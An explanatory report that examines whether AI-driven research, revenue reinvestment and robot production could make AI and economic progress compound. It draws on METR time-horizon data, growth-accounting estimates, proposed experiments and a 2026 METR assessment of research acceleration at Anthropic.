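The software loop is the core loop divided by 1 minus the self-feedback. The other two parts cover what extra revenue buys. Chips and data for training directly make the next model more capable, while chips for experiments and for running AI researchers speed up the search for better algorithms. The condition assumes that 1% more revenue leads to 1% more of each of these inputs.

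The earlier example of a loop that was too weak had a self-feedback of 0.4, a capability response of 0.8 and a progress response of 0.5. Suppose also that 1% more training chips raise capability by 0.8%, that 1% more research chips speed up algorithmic progress by 0.4%, and that data can be ignored. The outcome then depends on how much revenue rises when capability rises by 1%.

| Rise in revenue per 1% of capability | Software loop | Training purchases | Research purchases | Total |
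|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.2% | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| 0.3% | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 1.07 |

Reinvestment can therefore push a loop over the threshold when better software alone would not. The calibration that put the present software loop at 0.56 held computing power fixed, so it doesn't include this effect. Cunningham and colleagues left it out partly because the larger economic loops are slower and partly because including it would require five more elasticities.

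### Thirteen per cent, or six years

Davidson and his co-authors estimated the effect of automation on the whole economy. In their simplest model, whether growth is explosive depends only on labour's share of national income, how fast ideas get harder to find in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI has automated. If AI automates the same share in every sector, automating 8% of tasks doubles the economy's long-run growth rate, and raising that to 13% makes growth explosive.

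Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods, because diminishing returns have historically been much weaker in chip research than elsewhere. In the best-known simulation, which follows recent trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. Simulated output then becomes infinite within six years.

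Those six years depend on several generous assumptions. The model combines tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 1, the value at which the tasks left to people set no limit in the previous section's table. Davidson and colleagues say that this rules out bottlenecks, so the 13% and the six years both leave out the dampening described earlier. By Ord's theorem, output can become infinite at a fixed date only if the time per cycle shrinks toward zero, but a chip plant takes years to build. The simulation is better evidence that the loops strongly reinforce one another than of any particular date.

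Crossing the threshold may also change very little at first. Davidson and colleagues warn that a loop only just strong enough may take many decades to explode. Under the power-law equation, it could take even longer. An economy that starts at 2% growth a year with p = 1.1 is above the threshold, but its output would take 500 years to reach infinity. With p = 1.5, it would still take a century. Growth accelerates much sooner in the simulation because it begins with fully automated software research, in a field where efficiency already triples every year.

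### Who pays for the chips

Computing power is the best-measured part of the money loop. According to figures cited by Davidson and colleagues, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Some of this growth comes from chips that offer more computing power per dollar. If a dollar bought 40% more each year, for example, spending on chips would still have had to grow about 2.3-fold a year.

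Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that individual AI companies are already in a revenue loop. Such a loop can speed up AI progress long before AI visibly affects national output, because even the largest AI company is small compared with the economy. But the argument holds only while the company can buy more chips without driving up their price. If every laboratory bids for the same chips, some of the extra revenue pays for higher prices instead of more computing power. A company can also grow by taking customers from a rival, which increases its own budget but not the industry's total.

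Revenue also has to cover other costs before it can pay for growth. Suppose a company earns $100 from its models, spends $75 on electricity, staff and serving customers, and buys $100 worth of new chips. Its revenue pays for only $25 of the chips, so only that part is feedback from automation. Investors pay for the other $75, and if they stopped, the company could buy only a quarter as many chips.

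By the reinvestment formula, a stock of chips can double every seven months entirely out of its own earnings only if it earns back its full current price in about ten months, after all other costs and ignoring wear. Wear makes the requirement stricter, and so does research, because chips that run experiments earn nothing until the results reach a product. By the estimate mentioned earlier, experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. An industry whose chips take three years to pay for themselves could finance a doubling only about every two years, and would need outside money to grow faster.

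Investors still finance most of the leading laboratories' spending, so most of the present growth in computing power is not yet a closed loop. It is hard to measure how quickly that is changing. Cunningham and colleagues point to estimates, drawn from public filings, of research computing costs at several laboratories, but there is no record of how that spending has changed over time.

Investors' money also depends partly on AI progress. They invest more after an impressive model comes out, so for a while their confidence acts as feedback. But they are paying for revenue they expect later. If that revenue doesn't arrive, the investment stops, possibly all at once, whereas a loop financed by sales would slow down along with the sales.

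The expectations vary widely. In scenarios that Wachter and Wachter built to match industry forecasts and stock market valuations, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative economic growth by 2030, and its share of the economy ranges from 8% to 39%. Present investment is therefore a poor guide to how strong the revenue loop will be.

High spending on AI can be sensible even when little revenue has arrived. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe GATE, an economic model of AI automation in which growth surges more easily than they had expected. The model supports much larger investments in AI. That may justify an investor's decision to spend, but it doesn't mean that revenue from automation will fund further automation any sooner.

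Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks feedback through chips is more likely to sustain accelerating progress than feedback through software alone. Its paper *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance at about 50% for software alone, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for the production of more chips. These figures are judgements, but their order is plausible. Exact copying already gives a p of 1, so even a small improvement in production methods could make chip production accelerate, whereas software research first has to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chip production would be the slowest of the three, though, because each round involves building factories.

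### Robots that build robots

A robot's payback time gives a rough idea of how fast robots could multiply. Binder imagines a robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour. It replaces about $5,000 worth of work a week, so it pays for itself in six weeks. If it worked 40 hours a week, it would take 25 weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates a return of 200% a year after subtracting $25,000 a year for electricity, computing, maintenance and other wear. At that rate, the robot would pay for itself within six months.

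If owners put all of that return into more robots, the robot population would double within months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this a soft lower bound on growth, since such high returns would also attract outside capital, and production would then be limited only by how fast factories could build robots. That is right for the early years, but payback times depend on the price of robot labour, which would not stay at $30 an hour once millions of robots were competing for work.

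Binder's main estimate avoids prices for this reason. It uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. They show, for example, how much electricity and ore go into aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry needs. Binder replaces the workers with robots and chips, which become two more products for the economy to make. He then uses a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if they reinvested everything.

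With 2017 technology, physical output doubles about once a year. Binder reports several variations:

- Including construction delays lengthens the doubling time, but it stays well under two years.
- Making robots and chips ten times as expensive has no significant effect, because they are a small part of total output.
- Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants brings the doubling time closer to two years than one.
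- Reinvesting only half of output gives a doubling time of 20 months.

This is much slower than the six-week payback, even though both estimates come from the same essay. A robot needs a factory to work in and electricity to run on, and the economy has to copy those too. The difference is a good reason to distrust any estimate based only on the price of a robot.

The yearly doubling describes an economy that is already automated and makes mostly machinery, materials and energy. Production would double more slowly before then. Binder defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost. If AGI appeared today, he expects that overall production would take several years to double. He expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. He says current systems are not close to AGI.

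Forethought's *The industrial explosion* divides the process into three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots replace them in fully autonomous factories. Finally, very small machines build things almost atom by atom. *The industrial explosion* estimates that the first stage might raise physical output about tenfold. More productive workers could double output, better-run organisations could triple it, and having more people in manual jobs could double it again, for a total of 12 times before rounding down. However, each of these gains happens only once. Directing workers better doesn't produce more workers, so the feedback loop closes only in the second stage, when robots build robots.

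In the third stage, Forethought thinks the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly suggests that if useful robots could copy themselves as fast as fruit flies do, industry might expand at a similar pace. Living things show that fast self-copying is physically possible, but a fruit fly makes another fruit fly from food, while an industrial robot would also have to help build mines, power stations and chip plants. No machine does this yet, so these doubling times are much more speculative than Binder's.

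Actual robot production grows far more slowly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds an average doubling time of about three years across all types of robot. Most components are not in short supply, except for high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast rotation into slow, accurate movement. They limit the production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. Humanoid production would reach that limit in about 15 years if it doubled every three years, or in about five if it doubled every year.

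Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond, and new factories run by people or machines can make more reducers. But until those factories open, production cannot grow much faster than it does now. In Binder's scenario, tens of millions of robots are built within a few years of AGI, at least 40 times the present limit for humanoids. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because many of his robots would be arms or self-driving excavators, some of which may need fewer precise gears. Even so, the reducer limit suggests that the first few doublings would be slower than later ones.

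A three-year doubling time also doesn't mean that robots are building more robots, since production could rise just as fast if investors paid people to build them in ordinary factories. The feedback loop begins to close when having more robots reduces the human work needed to build the next one, and production counts don't measure that.

### Double-digit economic growth

Some people in the AI industry expect these loops to transform national economies soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that AI could raise economic growth to 10–15% a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, but stress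 that this too is very uncertain.

They think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and they show that a textbook growth model can produce an economic explosion. When capital replaces labour, labour no longer holds growth back, and the diminishing returns to capital weaken or disappear. But they doubt whether the real economy meets the model's conditions.

Moll and Imas start with how much richer people will be in 15 years and work out the growth rate from that. Being twice as rich would be a huge change, but it takes growth of only 4.7% a year. At 16.6%, people would be ten times as rich after 15 years and 100 times as rich after 30. Growth would also have to build up gradually, so it would need to be faster in the later years. If it stayed at 2% for the first five years, doubling within 15 would require about 6% a year for the other ten. This is a useful check on careless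 forecasts, but it's not an argument against fast growth, because a loop that compounds will produce numbers that seem absurd in advance.

The argument itself is that double-digit growth requires five things at once:

1. AI automates work quickly throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI has automated.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
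4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research and thereby makes technology itself advance explosively.

The second condition is the least obvious and probably the most important. Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose the output of automated goods doubles in a year and the output of everything else grows by 2%. If half of spending goes to automated goods, measured economic growth is about 51%. But if those goods have become so cheap that they account for only 5% of spending, measured growth is about 7%, even though their output still doubled. People would spend most of their money on things that were still scarce, such as land or personal care from another human.

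Binder's essay came out a month before Moll and Imas's, but it makes the strongest case for the other side. He accepts that human services will become expensive relative to manufactured goods. He thinks this doesn't matter, because it won't stop the machines from multiplying, and military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built, whatever it costs. He doesn't convert his result into gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's output, so to that extent both sides could be right.

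His calculation also removes the fifth condition, explosive research, because output in his model doubles every year without new technology. It challenges the second condition too. In an economy that reinvests most of its output, the spending goes to machines rather than consumer goods, and investment counts toward GDP. The automated share of spending could then stay high even if people had all the cheap goods they wanted. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest this way to keep up with one another. Moll and Imas doubt, in their third condition, that firms will invest on that scale. This is the main disagreement, and nobody has observed an economy that could test it.

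Moll and Imas have the better argument on timing. In a forecast that covers 10 to 15 years, a late arrival of AGI followed by several years of construction could take up the whole period. Binder treats a few years of slow adoption as negligible because AGI might arrive in 2030 or in 2050, which is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion ever happens.

Simulations by the research organisation RAND give a similar range. They compare a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them completely, and assume that the replacement is safe and successful. Annual GDP growth is 3.8 percentage points higher on average in the second world, and the median difference is 2.6 points. RAND describes this as an upper bound on the potential gains. The average is well above the median, so a minority of simulations with very fast growth pull it up.

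Moll has also bet on his view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho win unless inflation-adjusted US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year at some point before the end of 2033. Measuring from the previous peak excludes rebounds from recessions, and only humans count as persons. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others put up $60,000 against $240,000, so they can expect to gain only if they think the chance of such growth is above 20%.

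The 20% is only a rough guide to what either side believes, because if MacAskill's side won, people would already be much richer and the money would matter less. The bet also doesn't quite test the essay, because Moll would still win if the US economy grew by 12% a year in the early 2030s, even though the argument he made with Imas would then be wrong.

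## Telling exponential growth from linear and logistic growth

The bet between Moll and MacAskill depends only on how fast the US economy grows. To tell whether automation compounds, we need to know the shape of that growth and its cause, which require different tests because growth can fit an exponential perfectly without being caused by feedback.

### Growth rate against level

Plotted against time, most fast growth looks alike for the first few years. The shapes are easier to tell apart if you plot the percentage growth rate against the level reached so far:

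- Exponential growth gives a flat line.
- Logistic growth gives a straight line that falls to zero at the ceiling.
- Linear growth gives a curve that falls as 1 divided by the level, so the rate halves each time the level doubles.
- Super-exponential growth gives a rising line.

The table shows the growth rates of four curves that all start at 100 units and 50% a year.

| Level | Linear | Logistic (ceiling 1,000) | Exponential | Super-exponential (p = 1.1) |
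|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 44% | 50% | 54% |
| 500 | 10% | 28% | 50% | 59% |
| 900 | 6% | 6% | 50% | 62% |

The linear and logistic rates happen to be equal at 900 units, but the linear rate drops steeply at first and never reaches zero, while the logistic rate falls along a straight line and reaches zero at 1,000. If both axes are logarithmic, power-law growth appears as a straight line with slope p − 1, where p is the exponent in the power-law equation. Linear growth then has a slope of −1, exponential growth a slope of 0, and super-exponential growth a positive slope.

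The test needs accurate data, because a growth rate is calculated from two measurements and is affected by the errors in both. If each yearly figure may be off by up to 10%, true growth of 50% can be measured as anything from 23% to 83%.

### Ceilings in early data

The growth rate of a logistic curve is r × (1 − A/K), where r is the initial rate, A is the level and K is the ceiling. As the level rises from 1% to 10% of the ceiling, it doubles more than three times, but the growth rate only falls from 99% to 90% of r. At 50% of the ceiling, the rate is half of r and only one doubling is left, so the slowdown becomes obvious when there is little growth left to forecast.

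Ceilings fitted to early data are therefore unstable. For example, suppose three logistic curves with ceilings of 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000 units, and an exponential curve with no ceiling, all start at 100 units and add 50 in the first year. After three years they stand at 316, 327, 336 and 338. The curve with the lowest ceiling is already almost a third of the way up, but a measurement error of 5% is still enough to confuse any two of the curves. The best-fitting ceiling could therefore be 1,000, 10,000 or none.

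### Shapes that depend on the unit

The choice of measure can determine whether growth looks linear, logistic or exponential. A success rate has to level off because it cannot exceed 100%. Suppose three successive AI models solve 10%, 50% and 90% of the tasks on a test. The success rate rises by 40 points each time, and then can rise by at most 10 more. But the odds of success go from 1:9 to 1:1 to 9:1, rising ninefold at each step. That is exponential growth, and it can continue because odds have no upper limit.

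The ECI has a similar ambiguity because it is a scale of ability without a natural unit. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a given percentage increase in training compute raises the score by about the same amount, and this has held over many orders of magnitude. Linear growth in the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in training compute. They define capability as e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the ECI, so linear growth in the ECI also means exponential growth in capability. They note that this choice of definition doesn't affect their condition for acceleration.

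METR's time horizon converts ability into human working time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write a simple version of the method as:

log odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, α is the AI model's ability, and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the t at which the model has a 50% chance of success, so its logarithm is α/β. If α rises by the same amount every year, the horizon doubles at regular intervals, so linear growth in α and exponential growth in the horizon are the same finding.

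The claim that AI capabilities grow exponentially is incomplete without a unit. For compounding, the most relevant unit is the amount of work that machines do. The ECI and the time horizon instead measure how hard the work is, so a laboratory could double its automated work by running twice as many copies of the same model without changing either measure.

### METR's time horizons

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates horizons from 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering. Engineers were timed on the tasks, but METR had no valid timings for 29% of them and used an expert's estimate instead. The table shows some of the leading models. The last column gives the pace of growth since the model in the row above, based on release dates.

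| Model | Release | 50% time horizon (confidence interval) | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 5 minutes (3 to 10) | about 830 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes (32 to 106) | 80 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes (74 to 201) | 50 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes (117 to 480) | 137 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes (170 to 729) | 188 |

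METR has since lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%.

The doubling times in the last column vary too much to identify the shape of the curve. They do rule out linear growth over the whole period, because each doubling would then have taken about twice as long as the one before. Within 2025 alone, though, growth slowed, with doublings taking 50 days, then 137, then 188. The horizon grew almost exactly linearly that year, rising by a little under one minute a day both from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5.

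In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that such data support a plateau and an exponential equally well. They fitted a logistic curve to the 15 leading models in METR's earlier dataset and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint. METR's original study also tried a logistic curve but put the midpoint far in the future. The two studies used overlapping data and the same kind of curve, so their disagreement is an example of the unstable ceilings described above.

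The logistic curve had a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes against the measured horizons, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. That comparison is unfair to METR, which had fitted the logarithm of the horizon and so gave every model's percentage error equal weight. A fit in minutes depends almost entirely on the last few models, because a 10% error on GPT-5 counts for more than getting GPT-4 completely wrong. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say their aim is to show how fragile the forecasts are.

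The logistic fit has its midpoint in June 2025, when the best models in the earlier dataset had horizons of around 100 minutes. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so the fit implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. Opus 4.5, which the fit left out, scored 289 minutes on the same tasks, above that ceiling. Its confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this one model could not settle whether the ceiling was wrong.

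### A forecast for May 2026

A later measurement is a better test of a curve than a close fit to earlier measurements. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, and the chart Nguyen and Fithian analyse ends with that model. The table shows what each curve would have predicted for that date. Every curve except the logistic one starts from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes.

| Curve | Predicted time horizon |
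|---|---|
| Logistic, as fitted by Ge and colleagues | about 3 hours |
| Linear, at the pace of 2025 | 8 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days (METR's trend since 2019) | 10 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days (since 2023) | 13 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days (since 2024) | 19 hours |

METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, about five times the logistic ceiling and twice the linear prediction. It favours the fast exponential over the slower ones only weakly, because if the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was at the top of its confidence interval, even a doubling every 196 days would have reached about 22 hours by May. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member, projects the 2019–2025 trend to somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. It already describes its author's own forecasts for software engineering as much too conservative.

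METR calls its estimates of time horizons beyond 16 hours unreliable. A time horizon has no upper limit, but any fixed set of tasks has a hardest one. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The newer set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of them. In January 2026, METR already had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. When a model fails only a handful of tasks, one more success or failure can move its estimated horizon by hours. These tests would therefore hardly show whether growth continued, sped up or stopped above 16 hours.

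### The steeper slope since 2024

The shorter the period, the faster the trend looks. METR gives doubling times for both sets of tasks:

| Period | Earlier tasks | Newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with earlier estimates for the oldest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. Such a rise in the growth rate would mean super-exponential growth, so it matters whether the change is real and what caused it.

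Part of the steeper slope comes from the choice of tasks. With the newer set, METR's estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, though the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

Another part may come from the scale. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated how hard each task was for 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. The leading models crossed most of this easier range between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, just when the trend steepened.

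The easy stretch can't explain everything, however. The horizon rose at least 16-fold in the about 440 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was already an hour, and Mythos Preview. That is one doubling every 110 days at the slowest, still far quicker than one every 196 days. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend itself.

The remaining speed-up might have come from a single new technique. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, introduced training that rewards a model for working through problems step by step. Ge and colleagues treat the horizon as the product of two logistic curves, one for a model's basic abilities and one for this kind of reasoning, and they put the midpoint of the reasoning curve at June 2026. They prove that a product of several such curves with staggered midpoints grows exponentially before the first midpoint, then ever more slowly as each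 technique matures, and finally levels off. A long exponential trend would therefore need a steady supply of new techniques.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives a similar explanation based on spending. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of spending on computing power. Until then, laboratories can increase this training much faster than their total budgets grow. Such growth cannot last, and it doesn't require AI to help with AI research.

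If a new technique raises the growth rate once, a plot of growth rate against level steps up and then stays flat or falls, whereas the line keeps climbing if the loop strength is above 1. METR's time-horizon estimates are too imprecise to distinguish the two patterns.

### Growth from outside inputs

Even much better horizon data would not establish what causes the growth. If the return to research is 1, a human laboratory that triples its staff and chips every year can triple its algorithmic efficiency every year without any help from AI. A fully automated laboratory with a loop strength of exactly 1 could match that growth with a fixed stock of chips.

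Now suppose the human laboratory stops adding people and chips. The automated laboratory's efficiency still reaches 3, 9 and 27 times the starting level after one, two and three years. If difficulty rises in proportion to efficiency, the human laboratory's efficiency rises by the same amount each year, to 2.1, 3.2 and 4.3 times the starting level.

Outside inputs alone could explain much of the recent rise in the ECI. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. By their conversion, that adds about ten points a year to the ECI, and a yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds about seven more. Claude Opus 4.8, released no later than September 2026, scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a gain of ten points a year or more. Growth in training compute could account for most of that gain, though there are few data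 on training compute since 2024. Two scores are also too few to determine whether the ECI rose at a constant rate between them.

Burtsev also concludes from his model that fast growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. Finding out whether AI progress feeds itself requires changing one part of the loop, or at least measuring each part separately.

### Holding inputs fixed

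The most direct test of self-sustaining acceleration would be for a laboratory to hold a research group's staff and chips fixed, give the group each new AI model as it arrived, and track how fast its algorithms improved. If the percentage rate of improvement rose as the models got better, that would be evidence for compounding, and a falling rate would be evidence against it. The test would have to run for several model generations, because better algorithms take time to produce a better AI research assistant.

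*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposes a cheaper variant. Experimenters would randomly assign researchers computing budgets of different sizes and compare how much each group discovered. If groups with small budgets found almost nothing, AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would probably soon run out of useful experiments. A follow-up would check whether methods found in small training runs also work in large ones. But a test at the size of the best models requires as much computing power as those models do, so only a few companies could run it.

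Historical data can't replace this experiment because it comes from a period when computing power kept growing, so it can't show what developers would have found with a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute. In that case, capability would stall on a fixed stock of chips, however many methods the automated researchers invented. Gundlach and colleagues found that past gains did depend heavily on scale. But developers may have looked for methods that suit large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed stock, they might have looked for different methods and found them.

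A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's post doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine learning research. They would rather study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data and its inability to keep learning on the job. That is a sensible way to find out when AI could automate research, but it would provide little evidence about whether progress would accelerate afterwards.

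### Withdrawing AI help at random

A laboratory could also withhold AI from randomly chosen teams. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same research tasks. Random assignment matters because the engineers who use AI most may also be the most skilled or motivated, in which case they would have done more than others even without it.

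If teams without AI made just as much progress as teams with it, the core loop would have no measurable strength, which would be strong evidence against compounding through better software. A large difference would not establish compounding, however, because compounding requires the speedup from AI to keep growing as the models improve. If AI makes research twice as fast, and every later model also makes it exactly twice as fast as unaided work, the laboratory's pace doubles once and better models don't increase it further.

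The more useful trial therefore compares successive models with one another. In the earlier calibration, acceleration required each ECI point to raise research effort by about 15%, and staff surveys suggested about 9%. Suppose the time people take on comparable tasks typically varies by a factor of 1.6 in either direction. A trial of two models one point apart would then need about 1,400 tasks per group to have an 80% chance of telling 15% from 9% at the usual significance level. If the models were four points apart, the two rates would compound to uplifts of 75% and 41%, and about 85 tasks per group would be enough.

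A gain per point that stayed well below 15% generation after generation would be evidence against compounding. A gain that started low but rose with each generation would be weaker evidence against it, because it could cross the 15% threshold later.

Such trials have their own problems. Chan and colleagues point out that human performance is hard to reproduce, so results from different years may not be comparable. Testing old and new models in the same trial would avoid this, but companies withdraw old models, which is why METR could not re-estimate some of its earlier horizons. The choice of tasks also affects the results, because AI does relatively well on clearly defined work that it can split into parallel pieces, while people contribute more to long and ambiguous problems. Like the staff surveys, a trial of short tasks measures only how much faster people work, not the overall gain in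 research effort.

### Growth accounting

Growth accounting, which doesn't require an experiment, estimates how much each input contributed to growth and attributes the rest to other causes. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort by averaging the growth in staff, experimental computing and the running of AI systems, weighting each by its share of spending. This assumes that laboratories divide their budgets sensibly, so that an input's share of spending matches its contribution.

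Ho and Whitfill tried a version for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, with two inputs and continuous growth rates. Computing grew at about 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and algorithmic efficiency at 1.1, which is a tripling. They estimate that computing took about two-thirds of research spending, so research effort grew at:

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives a return to research of about 0.96. But if the stock of chips is fixed, extra AI researchers could increase only the labour part of research effort. This cuts the return by two thirds, to about 0.32, far below the 1 that compounding requires.

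This calculation is more careful than one based on counting authors, but it isn't decisive. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing, whereas one of Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates was far above 1 and the other far below. It also leaves out university research, which OpenAI uses for free. Ho and Whitfill think academic inputs probably grew more slowly than the laboratories' inputs, in which case the true return is higher. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

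Growth accounting can also test for feedback directly. If algorithmic progress sped up, an analyst could subtract the part of the speedup explained by growth in staff and purchased chips. A remainder that grew as AI models improved would be evidence for compounding, while no remainder would be evidence against it. The analyst has to treat the labour of AI systems, and chips bought with revenue from AI, separately from outside inputs because they are products of the feedback loop. Subtracting them too would hide the feedback, even if it were large.

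The leftover part is easy to misread. Chan and colleagues note that the computing power needed for a given result can fall because of better algorithms, better data or larger training runs, and the measure doesn't distinguish them. The measure can also keep improving after the best scores have stopped rising. For example, reaching a score of 50% on a test might take less computing power every year while the best score anyone achieves stays at 75%.

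### Figures that laboratories could publish

Most of these tests need numbers that only the AI companies have. Cunningham and colleagues name three as the biggest unknowns:

- how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the laboratories
- how research spending divides between people, data, experiments and running AI systems
- how much AI models contribute to research, for example the share of technical advances they produce

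Figures on total research spending would also help, but a laboratory would have to publish its own price index alongside them, because computing gets cheaper every year while salaries do not.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, and think that companies could fairly easily report their number of researchers, how they divide their computing power, and computing's share of research spending. None of these is enough to identify feedback by itself. A shrinking research staff suggests automation, but staff could also grow as automation advances, because people become more valuable as long as some of the work still requires them. Headcount also depends on funding and the job market. The figures are more informative together. If a laboratory devoted a growing share of its computing power to AI systems that do research while its algorithms improved no faster, that would be evidence against compounding,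 because the added automated labour would not be speeding up progress.

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish some of the relevant data. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), both have reported measures of staff productivity, and OpenAI has also reported the speed of experiments and how often its agents succeed, or need help, on tasks of different lengths.

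A survey of research managers would cost much less than most of these tests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking how much more progress a team would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice of both. If managers answered 1.3 times, 1.5 times and about two times, the separate gains would multiply to roughly the joint gain, so the two inputs could partly substitute for each other. If they answered 1.05, 1.05 and two, neither input would be of much use without the other, and adding many AI researchers would achieve little with a fixed stock of chips. The managers would be guessing, but they make such decisions every week.

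## Measured acceleration in AI laboratories

Until late 2026, outsiders could judge the pace of research inside an AI company only from what the company chose to publish. From 12 August to 29 October that year, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI.

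### Who asked for the assessment

Anthropic invited METR to do the work and did not pay for it. Co-founder Sam McCandlish writes, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that Anthropic started the process earlier in the year and that METR was free to reach its own conclusions. METR is funded by donations, but it discloses on its website that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access to their models and free usage for its research. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public for the first time, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported, and investors might well welcome the news that the company's research had doubled in speed.

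METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents, and it interviewed about 15 people. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. METR concedes that outsiders therefore have to rely on its judgement more than they should, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

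### Two years of progress in one

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to findings quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement, which also draws on the redacted evidence, is that the pace is about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, and its team did not fully agree.

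METR's estimate includes three models that Anthropic had not released. They finished training in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. With the public models alone, thezvi notes, one could still argue that the only change of pace was a jump when Mythos Preview arrived.

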